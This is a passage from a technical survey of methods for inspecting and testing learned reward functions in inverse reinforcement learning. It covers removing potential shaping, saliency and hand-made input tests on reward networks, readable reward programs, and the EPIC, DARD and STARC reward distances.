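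In their gridworlds, Jenner and Gleave gave Φ a separate value in each cell. With f(x) = |x|, this makes both cost functions convex in Φ, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. In larger environments, Φ is usually a neural network, so that guarantee no longer holds. The learned reward can be a black box, because the search only evaluates it.

In continuous environments, a gradient search can badly misestimate the distance between two rewards after shaping is removed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) used one on two rewards that differed only by shaping and got a distance of 0.58, when the correct distance was 0.

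Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, replace the search with a formula. They treat the states as points on a graph and the shaping term as the gradient of Φ, as in vector calculus. The divergence at a state is the total reward on the moves out of it minus γ times the total reward on the moves into it. They prove that every family of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one reward with zero divergence everywhere, and that this reward also has the smallest sum of squares. In a small environment, it can be found by solving a system of linear equations, one per state.

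Here are the solutions for the row, all from the same shaped reward. The two costs use f(x) = |x|.

| Reward | Entering cell 4 | Staying in cell 4 | Leaving cell 4 | The other five moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −1.20 to 0.80 |
| Lowest sparsity cost | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest smoothness cost | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.29 to −0.19 |

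All three methods make cell 4 stand out again, but none recovers the true reward exactly. The smoothness cost splits the reward between the moves into and out of cell 4, so the reward never jumps by the full amount. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this cost, so the table uses the constant that makes the other five moves zero. The least-squares solution needs no search, but it gives every move a nonzero reward, so it is less suited to a heatmap.

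Other papers choose a single reward from each family for reasons other than inspecting it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) does so to compare rewards when the data cover few transitions. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for policies that are robust across a set of possible rewards, and first removes duplicates that differ only by shaping.

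### Gridworlds with known shaping

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on two rewards in a 10 × 10 grid. The Goal reward is 1 on a square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. The Path reward favours a particular diagonal route to the goal. They left each reward unshaped or shaped it with the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), with minus that distance, or with random potentials.

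The method recovered a reward close to the original Goal reward in every case, including the random shaping, which had made the map especially confusing. When there was no shaping, it left the reward largely unchanged. The choice between |x| and the logarithm made little difference.

The Path reward is a harder test because it isn't sparse, so its sparsity penalty is fairly high even without shaping. The method still recovered something similar to the original because the shaped versions had higher penalties. The true reward doesn't have to be sparse for the method to work, as long as no shaped version of it is much sparser.

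### The same method on rewards from AIRL

In those tests, the input was always the true reward plus shaping, so a simple equivalent reward existed. Jenner and Gleave then trained AIRL on expert demonstrations from both grids, learning a separate reward for every transition, and preprocessed the learned rewards. The results were still far from the true reward. Rewards learned from simulated preference comparisons were also very noisy, but the goal tended to be somewhat more visible after preprocessing.

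They conclude that AIRL had not learned a complicated but validly shaped version of the true reward. This seems right, because the search had just undone three kinds of shaping on the same grids and should have been able to undo a fourth.

Removing shaping also leaves most ordinary errors in place, because a potential has too few values to fit them. If the agent can stay put or move to any neighbouring cell, a 10 × 10 grid has 460 transitions, while a potential has only 100 values. If each transition's reward had an independent random error, subtracting the best-fitting shaping term would remove only about 22% of the squared error. The noise left on the map therefore mostly reflects the learned reward.

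In theory, the method should have worked. At its optimum, AIRL recovers the expert's advantage function. In a deterministic environment, this equals the true reward plus a shaping term, which preprocessing removes. So either the training runs did not reach this optimum, the expert was not soft-optimal for the true reward, or the map included transitions that the theory doesn't cover.

The last explanation probably accounts for much of the failure. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations can't rule out potential shaping or any change to the reward on moves the expert never makes. Preprocessing removes only the shaping. An expert that heads for a corner of the grid makes few of the 460 moves, and if the learner doesn't make the others either, a table of rewards keeps their starting values. By contrast, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in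 environments with only 16 states.

Jenner and Gleave show the AIRL results as heatmaps, without a measure of error or a score for the learner, so readers can't easily tell a poor training run from a typical one. They close by suggesting that reward learning often converges to something significantly different from what the user intended, which is more than a few small experiments can support. But *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports similar evidence from the maze in the AIRL paper. AIRL's rewards there were also far from the true reward when measured with a distance that ignores shaping, although the policies trained alongside them did reasonably well.

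*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in robot simulations. They took the final reward from a GAIL-type method and trained a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment. If that reward had been the true one plus shaping, the new policy should in theory have matched the expert. Instead, it got a negative score on Ant and stopped improving at a mediocre level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. This is weaker evidence about AIRL, because a GAIL discriminator does not converge to a shaped reward, even in theory.

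To fix the reward, they trained the discriminators on all past behaviour instead of only the latest, averaged five of them, and occasionally restarted the policy during training. Policies trained on the resulting reward did much better. These changes expose the discriminators to more varied behaviour and reduce the effect of their individual errors but do nothing about shaping, which suggests that shaping was not the main problem.

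It makes no difference whether you preprocess AIRL's f or its g. They differ by γh(s′) − h(s), which is itself potential shaping, so the search has the same candidates from both. If preprocessing changes the map of g a lot, either training left some shaping in g or the true reward is not sparse.

Jenner and colleagues also show how to detect errors other than shaping without any search. Their method compares two routes of two steps each that share a start state and an end state. Shaping adds γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the discounted reward of both, so it can't change the gap between them. From cell 3, going to cell 4 and back earns 0.9 under the true reward, and going to cell 2 and back earns 0. Under the shaped reward, they earn 0.33 and −0.57, and the gap is still 0.9. If two AIRL runs give different gaps, their rewards differ by more than shaping. In environments like the row, where any two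 moves from a state can lead back to a common state one step later, if the gaps are equal everywhere, the runs differ only by shaping.

### Which rewards should count as equivalent

Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policy, but a learning algorithm may find that policy easily with one and never with the other. Jenner and Gleave list this as one way their family of equivalent rewards is too large, and note that it is hard to predict how shaping will affect an algorithm.

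The most readable reward may be among the hardest to learn from. With a single reward at the goal, an agent gets no feedback until it arrives. Shaping by the optimal value function gives the best action in each state the highest immediate reward, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

Sapora and colleagues search the same family of rewards as preprocessing, but they look for the potential that makes training fastest. An evolutionary algorithm tries 64 potentials in each of 300 generations and selects for those that let a new policy collect reward soonest. Using the expert's value estimates as the potential helped on Ant but hindered training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suspect that these estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, while a new policy spends its time in other states.

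*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) favors explaining the original reward after training, because more interpretable versions can perform worse. Preprocessing can avoid this drop in performance if the simplified reward is used only for the heatmap and any training is done on the original.

A clean map can also be wrong when the environment changes. Shaping preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics only if the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A reward network that takes the state and action as input instead ties the next state's value to the action that used to lead there. Suppose the learned reward in the row is the advantage, stored by action. Preprocessing removes the soft value and leaves a map that points to cell 4. If the two actions then swap effects, pressing "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 2. The same correction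 now gives that move a reward of 0.9 × (13.01 − 10.87), or about 1.9, although the true reward is 0. A map drawn from the old moves doesn't show this error, so it is worth drawing the new environment's moves as well.

If the dynamics will never change, we can also move reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this S′-redistribution. Allowing it could remove more noise from a heatmap, but if the outcome probabilities did change, the simplified reward might lead to different behaviour from the original.

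Jenner and Gleave hoped that knowing part of the dynamics would permit a larger family. The follow-up by Jenner and colleagues rules out much of this. Suppose we know that an environment is a grid without teleportation, but not where the walls are or how often a move goes wrong. They prove that potential shaping is still the only term we can add to any reward and be sure of preserving the optimal policies. The proof requires that whenever a state can lead to two different states, different actions could lead to each of them.

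### When the true reward is dense

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, and the expert's true reward is −0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, shaping can turn this into a reward of 0 for every step except the last, which gets 0.9. The sparsity cost is lower for this second version whenever fewer than one transition in nine ends an episode. The heatmap then shows a reward for reaching the goal, although the expert's true reward only penalizes the time taken to get there.

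Demonstrations cannot show which description is right, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour. The sparse map is a conventional way to display the whole family of equivalent rewards, and its blank areas are part of that convention. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents preprocessing as a way to evaluate reward models and suggests that characteristics of the simplified reward may also apply to the original. This is true of the optimal policy but not of sparsity, which the search introduces.

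Comparing the sparse and smooth maps helps somewhat, since a feature that appears in only one of them may come from the cost function. Outside knowledge about the expert helps more. The normalisation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also picks one reward from the family, but by fixing the average reward in each state. Someone who knows that every step uses fuel can include that penalty in the average, and it will stay on the map.

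## Inspecting rewards for images, robots and text

One picture can show the reward for every move in a 10 × 10 grid. There are too many possible game screens, robot postures and paragraphs to show this way, so anyone inspecting a reward for them has to pick a small part of the function and will miss any fault elsewhere.

### Curves over time

The simplest replacement for a heatmap is a curve of the reward along a recorded episode. For an agent that always moves right from cell 1 of the four-cell row, the true reward gives the curve 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shaping with the steadily rising potential used earlier changes it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, which doesn't show when the agent reaches the rewarded cell. Shaping can therefore distort a curve as easily as a heatmap.

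Jenner and Gleave plotted two learned rewards for mountain car over five expert episodes, before and after searching for a simpler equivalent reward. They fitted both rewards to a simulated person's choices between trajectory fragments, not to demonstrations. For the first reward, the simulated person judged fragments by the true reward. For the second, Jenner and Gleave added shaping from the optimal value function, because real people tend to give credit for progress.

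The simplified curves were easier to read, especially in the shaped case, but still noisy. As in the gridworlds, the same search gave clean results on the true reward with shaping added by hand, so the remaining noise is probably error in the learned rewards. This control takes little work and is worth repeating wherever a true reward is available.

A curve shows rewards only for recorded moves. The curve for the agent that always moves right would look the same if moving left from cell 4 had a reward of 50. Plotting episodes from a random or half-trained policy alongside the expert's shows more of the reward function.

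### Which pixels change the reward

For images, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, borrowed three methods that researchers already used on other neural networks.

- **Gradient saliency** measures how much the reward changes per unit change in each pixel, and draws the result as a heatmap over the image.
- **Occlusion** blurs one region of the image at a time and records how far the reward moves.
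- **Hand-made inputs** are images that someone builds to test a particular guess about the reward.

Gradient saliency suits small images in which every pixel means something on its own. Occlusion suits video games, where objects cover many pixels and changing a single pixel hardly matters. Michaud and colleagues also tried several more elaborate methods, which performed poorly.

A saliency map for GAIL or AIRL depends on which function we differentiate. Let x be the discriminator's logit. The gradient of log D is the gradient of x multiplied by 1 − D, and the gradient of GAIL's −log(1 − D) is the gradient of x multiplied by D. At D = 0.99, a saliency map of log D is only 1% as bright as a map of x, so no pixel seems to matter in the frames where the discriminator is most confident. We can avoid this by differentiating x instead.

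The next state enters AIRL's f only through γh(s′), so a saliency map of f over the next image shows the learned value function, not the reward. As with heatmaps, g is the function to inspect.

### The reward that fired when no goal was visible

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward networks by regression to predict the true reward of each transition in an expert's episodes, rather than using IRL. This is much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour, so the results should be more faithful.

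Their gridworld produces 11 × 11 grey images. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the goal. The reward network receives the images from before and after each move. The environment's own code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second.

The saliency maps were bright almost entirely in the second image, so the network could not be following the same procedure. An agent that has reached the goal hides it in the second image, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal is visible there and 1 if not. They built three transitions to test this.

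| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Strongly negative |

The first two results match the guess, but the third doesn't quite, because the shortcut would give 0. A network that starts at 1 and subtracts about 1 for every visible goal would fit all three.

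Policies trained on the faulty reward were still good. Michaud and colleagues made a second environment with goals in both corners, where the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The true values are 1 and 0. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards achieved almost identical returns, presumably because reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than anything else.

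Michaud and colleagues suggest an environment where this would go wrong, in which touching a certain object removes all the goals. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward networks on two Atari games, with a true reward of 1 for scoring a point and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, occlusion maps showed that the network relied mostly on the ball's position. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network trained on that game relied mostly on the score display.

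The difference comes from when each game updates the displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in some corner pixels. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to be useful. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's output became very noisy.

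They also trained policies on each reward, with and without the score on the screen. The returns below are measured with the true reward.

| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

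The learned rewards were much less successful here than in the gridworld. Policies trained on them got 35% to 58% of the return of policies trained on the true reward, although Michaud and colleagues call the Seaquest results somewhat comparable.

These results would have been hard to predict from the saliency maps. The Seaquest network relied mainly on the score, yet removing it reduced the return of the network's policy by only 24%, compared with 47% for the true reward. In Breakout, the learned reward didn't use the score at all, but its policy's return still fell by 37%. Much of the loss may therefore come from changing the policy's input, though chance could also explain some of it because there is only one figure per case.

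Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari. This advice probably applies even more strongly to GAIL and AIRL, because an expert usually has a higher score than the learner and a discriminator could tell them apart from the displayed score alone.

### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

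Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. To test this, they moved the bricks and tunnel sideways, and the bright area didn't reliably move with them. Its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

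In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was almost always bright. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, but the display's brightness followed much the same pattern each time, so they could not have used it to predict which change would hurt performance most. They also found no consistent relationship between how close enemies were and how bright they appeared, either in measurements over 1,000 frames or when they moved the enemies by hand, although they had the impression that enemies lit up as they came closer.

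These experiments concerned policies in two games. A reward is easier to test because a reward network outputs a value for an edited state immediately, while the effect of an edit on a policy may appear only many steps later. The gridworld study shows how to combine the methods. It used the saliency map to find a possible rule, then tested that rule with hand-made transitions.

The game might never produce an edited image, which weakens it as a test. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game's internal state, such as the position of an enemy, and let the game redraw the screen. In Michaud and colleagues' original gridworld, a goal is always either visible or under the agent, so their image with no goal could not occur there. The image shows which rule the network follows, but not a mistake it would make in that environment.

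Michaud and colleagues point out that saliency methods treat every change in the reward as equally important, a more basic limitation that testing also can't fix. Doubling all rewards changes every output but doesn't change the optimal policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, however, may completely change the policy while barely changing the outputs.

### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

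*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* avoids impossible states by letting an agent act in the environment. An algorithm takes part of a recorded episode and generates an alternative that starts from the same state. The user sees both and the average reward for each. If a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

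Most alternatives would teach the user little, so the algorithm searches for pairs that do well on six criteria. The two stretches should:

- differ clearly in reward
- otherwise resemble each other
- start at a point where the choice of action matters
- be short
- be plausible behaviour for a policy trained on the reward
- differ from the pairs already shown

The experiments used a reward that AIRL had learned in a gridworld of a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the user, and after training on the pairs it predicted the rewards of new trajectories better, though not perfectly. A person may learn more or less from the same pairs.

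Potential shaping can also mislead someone who compares trajectories, because it can raise the reward of one stretch more than the other. This effect disappears if the two stretches also end in the same state after the same number of steps, like the two-step routes that Jenner and colleagues compare, and the user looks at discounted totals instead of averages.

### A robot game: sweeping one variable

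A robot's state is often a short list of numbers with known meanings, so we can change one number and hold the rest fixed. Sohm and colleagues did this with the GAIL discriminator from their tabletop game, KlaskTron-IL. They took expert transitions from their validation set, varied only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, and recorded the discriminator's logit.

The logit fell steadily as the distance grew. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was −1.0. But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to D between 0.50 and 0.52. With GAIL's formula, the reward is 0.693 far from the ball and 0.739 next to it. Over a full episode of 250 steps, staying next to the ball would earn a total of about 185, which is about 11.5 more than staying far away.

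The policy trained on this discriminator played poorly. Against a copy of itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, about the same as behavioural cloning's 0.102. It also ended 20% of episodes by putting its peg in a goal, compared with 16% for cloning.

The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because any curve that always slopes downwards gets −1.0, however shallow it is, and a smooth network will often produce such a curve when only one input changes. The direction of the slope is sensible, since the expert program had itself trained with a bonus for being near the ball. But a player also has to approach the ball to hit it, so the sweep can't show whether closeness is part of the expert's goal or only a means of hitting the ball.

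Sohm and colleagues don't claim that the narrow range caused the poor play. The difference in speed limits between expert and learner could also be responsible, as the accuracy figures for this run suggested. They propose that engineers could probe a discriminator to find useful reward terms even when it fails as a reward, but one feature from one trained discriminator is weak evidence for that. Repeating the sweep for every input and comparing the ranges would show which inputs the discriminator relies on most.

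### Recovering a language model's training reward

A language model can also serve as the expert. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this known reward from the models' outputs.

The method is a form of maximum margin IRL, not GAIL or AIRL. It compares a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before training, and adjusts a reward so that the non-toxic output scores higher. Pairs ranked in the wrong order count double. The reward is a weighted sum of the original language model's activations, and that model stays fixed.

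Joselowitz and colleagues report up to 85% accuracy at predicting human preferences, measured on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic texts. Elsewhere in the paper they give 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The error breakdown in their appendix implies an overall accuracy of about 75% for the smaller model, because its reward correctly classified 99% of the non-toxic texts but only half of the toxic ones. For the larger model, it implies about 85%, with 74% of the non-toxic texts and 95% of the toxic ones classified correctly.

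An audit aims to find the reward that training actually used, including its mistakes, so human labels are also not quite the right standard. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the classifier it was supposed to recover on only 72% of the texts, less often than it agreed with the human labels. One likely reason is that the method already puts toxic text on one side of each pair and non-toxic text on the other, which makes it similar to training a new toxicity classifier.

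But the recovered reward depends on the language model's behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the procedure with models whose anti-toxicity training had failed, leaving their output almost unchanged. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test text as non-toxic, and the reward from the larger one identified only 18% of the toxic texts.

They inspected the rewards by editing texts and comparing the scores, the text equivalent of using the hand-made image. Removing an insult from a complaint about a Wikipedia page raised the true reward from 1.3 to 4.1. The larger model's recovered reward rose from −8.7 to −2.3, but the smaller model's barely moved, from 1.37 to 1.39. Rewording a polite message about deleting an article left the true reward at about 5 but lowered the larger model's recovered reward from 18.3 to 7.8, a bigger change than removing the insult had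 caused.

Joselowitz and colleagues also looked at how far the behaviour determines the reward. For the smaller model, they saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these versions classified texts about equally well but assigned very different scores. Some gave high rewards to non-toxic text, while others strongly penalised toxic text. The researchers see this variation as a strength, since each version might reflect a different human preference.

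That interpretation is doubtful, because all 60 versions came from the same data in one training run and differ in how long they were trained. Part of the variation is also a shift or change of scale, which comparisons within pairs barely constrain. The ambiguity is real, but it isn't evidence of differences between people.

The weights of these rewards aren't readable, either. Joselowitz and colleagues chose a weighted sum partly so that people could interpret it, but it adds up internal activations that have no names.

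### Eight features with readable weights

Wiliński and colleagues use eight response features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, length and the shares of five topics. Their discriminator also takes the squares and pairwise products of these features, so it has 44 weights plus a constant. They fitted one discriminator to answers written for adults and another to answers written for children.

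The weights revealed a flaw in the reward: other features being equal, it kept rising with answer length. Length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), had a weight of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and its square also had a positive weight. When a language model fine-tuned on the demonstrations was then trained against a fixed discriminator, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. In the adult discriminator, the two length terms alone make the odds that an answer is a demonstration about ten times as high at 1,480 tokens as at 574.

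A second measurement confirmed the problem. Wiliński and colleagues computed how often the discriminator ranked a random demonstration above a random answer from the model. The rate would be 50% by chance, but by the end it was only 8%, so the discriminator usually judged the model's answers to be more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations.

Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers at about 650 tokens. The resulting model beat the original in 86% of decided comparisons, compared with 58% when the discriminator was fixed. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well. With that change, the copy that had already learned from the demonstrations won 84% of decided comparisons, whether or not the discriminator was refitted.

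Reading the weights takes some care. The adult discriminator has a weight of −1.78 on helpfulness times length and 2.68 on harmlessness times length, so the effect of a longer answer depends on its other qualities. An algorithm groups words into topics, and these topics differ from run to run. Another language model assigns the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and its judgements can't be inspected the way the weights can.

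The weights also describe a difference between the demonstrations and one particular model. Once the averages of all 44 terms match, the best discriminator has every weight at zero, just as GAIL's reward goes flat. A positive weight on length therefore means that, with the other terms held fixed, length helped to separate the demonstrations from the answers used to fit the discriminator. It doesn't mean that the demonstrator values long answers.

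The discriminator partly detects which model wrote the text. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people. In one test, a discriminator ranked them above another model's answers 87% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with instructions for a particular audience and one without, the figure was 68%. A quality outside the eight features, such as factual accuracy, can affect the reward only through its effect on those features.

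### Rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, replace the reward network with a short Python program. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes several candidate programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. An evolutionary search scores the programs with AIRL's discriminator loss, shows the language model the states that a program handles worst, asks for a corrected version and keeps the best.
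3. A policy trains on the best program, and its trajectories become new examples of non-expert behaviour.

They first tried this on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of gridworlds with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs rated every expert state in the test data above every non-expert state. Policies trained on them usually did as well as policies trained on the true reward. On a mixture of tasks the success rates were 92% and 95%, compared with 31% for GAIL, which had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because they could read the contents of each cell directly, while GAIL's network had to interpret pictures.

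The results for simulated robots are closer. These are average returns over five runs, with GPT-4o writing the programs.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 6512 |

Sapora and colleagues think GRACE performs worse on Humanoid because a language model has difficulty reasoning about long lists of numbers. They expect neural networks to remain better for raw images too.

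A program is easier to check than a network, but it isn't necessarily the expert's reward. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example, so the search started with the information that success comes at the end. GRACE also leaves out AIRL's second network, h, so its formula doesn't separate the reward from the value of later states.

The method sometimes adds shaping on purpose. If a policy learns poorly from a reward program, the language model is given full expert trajectories and told to make the reward rise steadily along them. This shaping greatly improved learning on a task with two doors. However, it also makes the program resemble a value function, and the added terms need not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so they could change the optimal policy.

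A perfect score on recorded states doesn't guarantee a good reward either. Sapora and colleagues invented three new tasks because the language model might remember existing ones from its training data. In one, opening a matching door, policies trained with the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for policies trained with the true reward.

Their tests on Android phones show why a readable reward program is useful. The expert examples showed people setting timers and using the stopwatch in the Clock app, while the other examples came from different apps, such as Calendar and Settings. A program could separate the two perfectly by checking whether the Clock app is open. An auditor could see this shortcut in the program's code, but would need carefully edited screens to find it in a neural network.

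## Testing whether the recovered reward is correct

A policy can match the expert even if the reward behind it is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives the example of an agent that can reach three places, A, B and C. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, although the person would prefer B.

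The same paper reran AIRL in the maze from the 2017 experiments, using nine random seeds. The policy trained alongside a state-only reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained from scratch on the finished AIRL reward in the same maze scored −27.3.

The strongest test compares the recovered reward directly with the true one, which is possible only if the researchers chose the expert's reward. A transfer test, which trains a new policy on the recovered reward in a changed environment, is weaker because its result depends on one policy in one environment. A correct reward can also fail this test if the new policy trains badly.

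### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping and scale

Simply subtracting one reward from the other would count shaping and scale as errors. It would also treat two tiny rewards with opposite signs as similar, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the distance that *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced to solve this. It has three steps:

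1. Choose a distribution over states, one over actions, and a coverage distribution over the transitions to compare.
2. Replace each reward R with its canonical form, C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM. Here M(s) is the average reward for going from s to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and M is the average of M(s) over all states.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

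The second step removes shaping. Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1. It also lowers M(s) by 1, so subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term γM(s′) cancels the effect of the next state's potential in the same way. The third step removes any difference in scale or constant offset. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

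In the four-cell row with a potential of 10 in cell 4 and uniform distributions, M(s) for the shaped reward is −6.75 in cell 4 and 2.25 in each of the other cells, so their mean M is 0. The canonical value for staying in cell 4 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (−6.75) + 6.75 = 0.675. The true reward gives the same canonical value, 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.675.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
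|---|---|---|---|
| Entering cell 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.675 |
| Staying in cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Leaving cell 4 | 1 | −9 | −0.225 |
| Any other move | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |

The canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. The reward recovered by assuming a discount factor of 0.5 is 0.19 from the true reward, and the expert's advantage, stored as a table of states and actions, is 0.39 from it. Both of these rewards fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so EPIC detects errors that no imitation score can.

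A small EPIC distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even under different dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how thinly the distribution covers those transitions. This bound is very loose. With uniform coverage of all 32 combinations of state, action and next state in the row, it can be as high as 2,560D. An agent starting in cell 1 can never lose more than 7.29, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.003. In practice, EPIC is more useful for ranking rewards than for bounding this loss.

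The maze results show how well the ranking works. The distances below use transitions from a policy that acts at random, and the returns come from new policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the training maze | Return in the changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
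| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

A distance of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of 0.35 with the true reward, and a distance of 0.78 to a correlation of −0.20. Both AIRL rewards were poor and led to poor policies.

The researchers designed the reward in the last row, Mirage, to be misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so the EPIC distance is tiny when the coverage distribution comes from random behaviour alone. The distance rises to 0.40 with a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gets around the wall and then wanders. An EPIC distance therefore means little unless the coverage distribution is stated with it.

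### What DARD and STARC changed

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 4 or a robot teleporting across a room, because another environment might allow them. But a network that never trained on such transitions gives them arbitrary values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which draws the next states in those averages from a model of the environment, so most of the transitions it evaluates are possible.

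On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, EPIC gave a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned by regression. This ranked the preference reward slightly higher, but the policy trained on it scored 32.8, while the policy trained on the regression reward scored 82.3. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

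DARD has two drawbacks for testing AIRL. It assumes that the dynamics stay much the same, but a transfer test changes them. It also compares each transition with its neighbours, so it mostly measures noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the point maze, the environment that AIRL studies use most.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. One version works like this:

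1. Fix any policy, such as random choice, and compute its value function V under the reward.
2. Replace the reward of each state-action pair with its expected value of R + γV(s′) − V(s).
3. Divide by the overall size of the result, then measure the ordinary distance between the two rewards.

The STARC paper proves that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range of possible returns. EPIC lacks this property because its guarantee is relative to the size of the reward values, which can be large even where all policies earn nearly the same return. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

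STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. On Reacher, the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite rewards. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise that can only raise the estimate. The estimates still correctly ranked the equivalent pair as closer than the opposite pair, but they can't be read as true distances.

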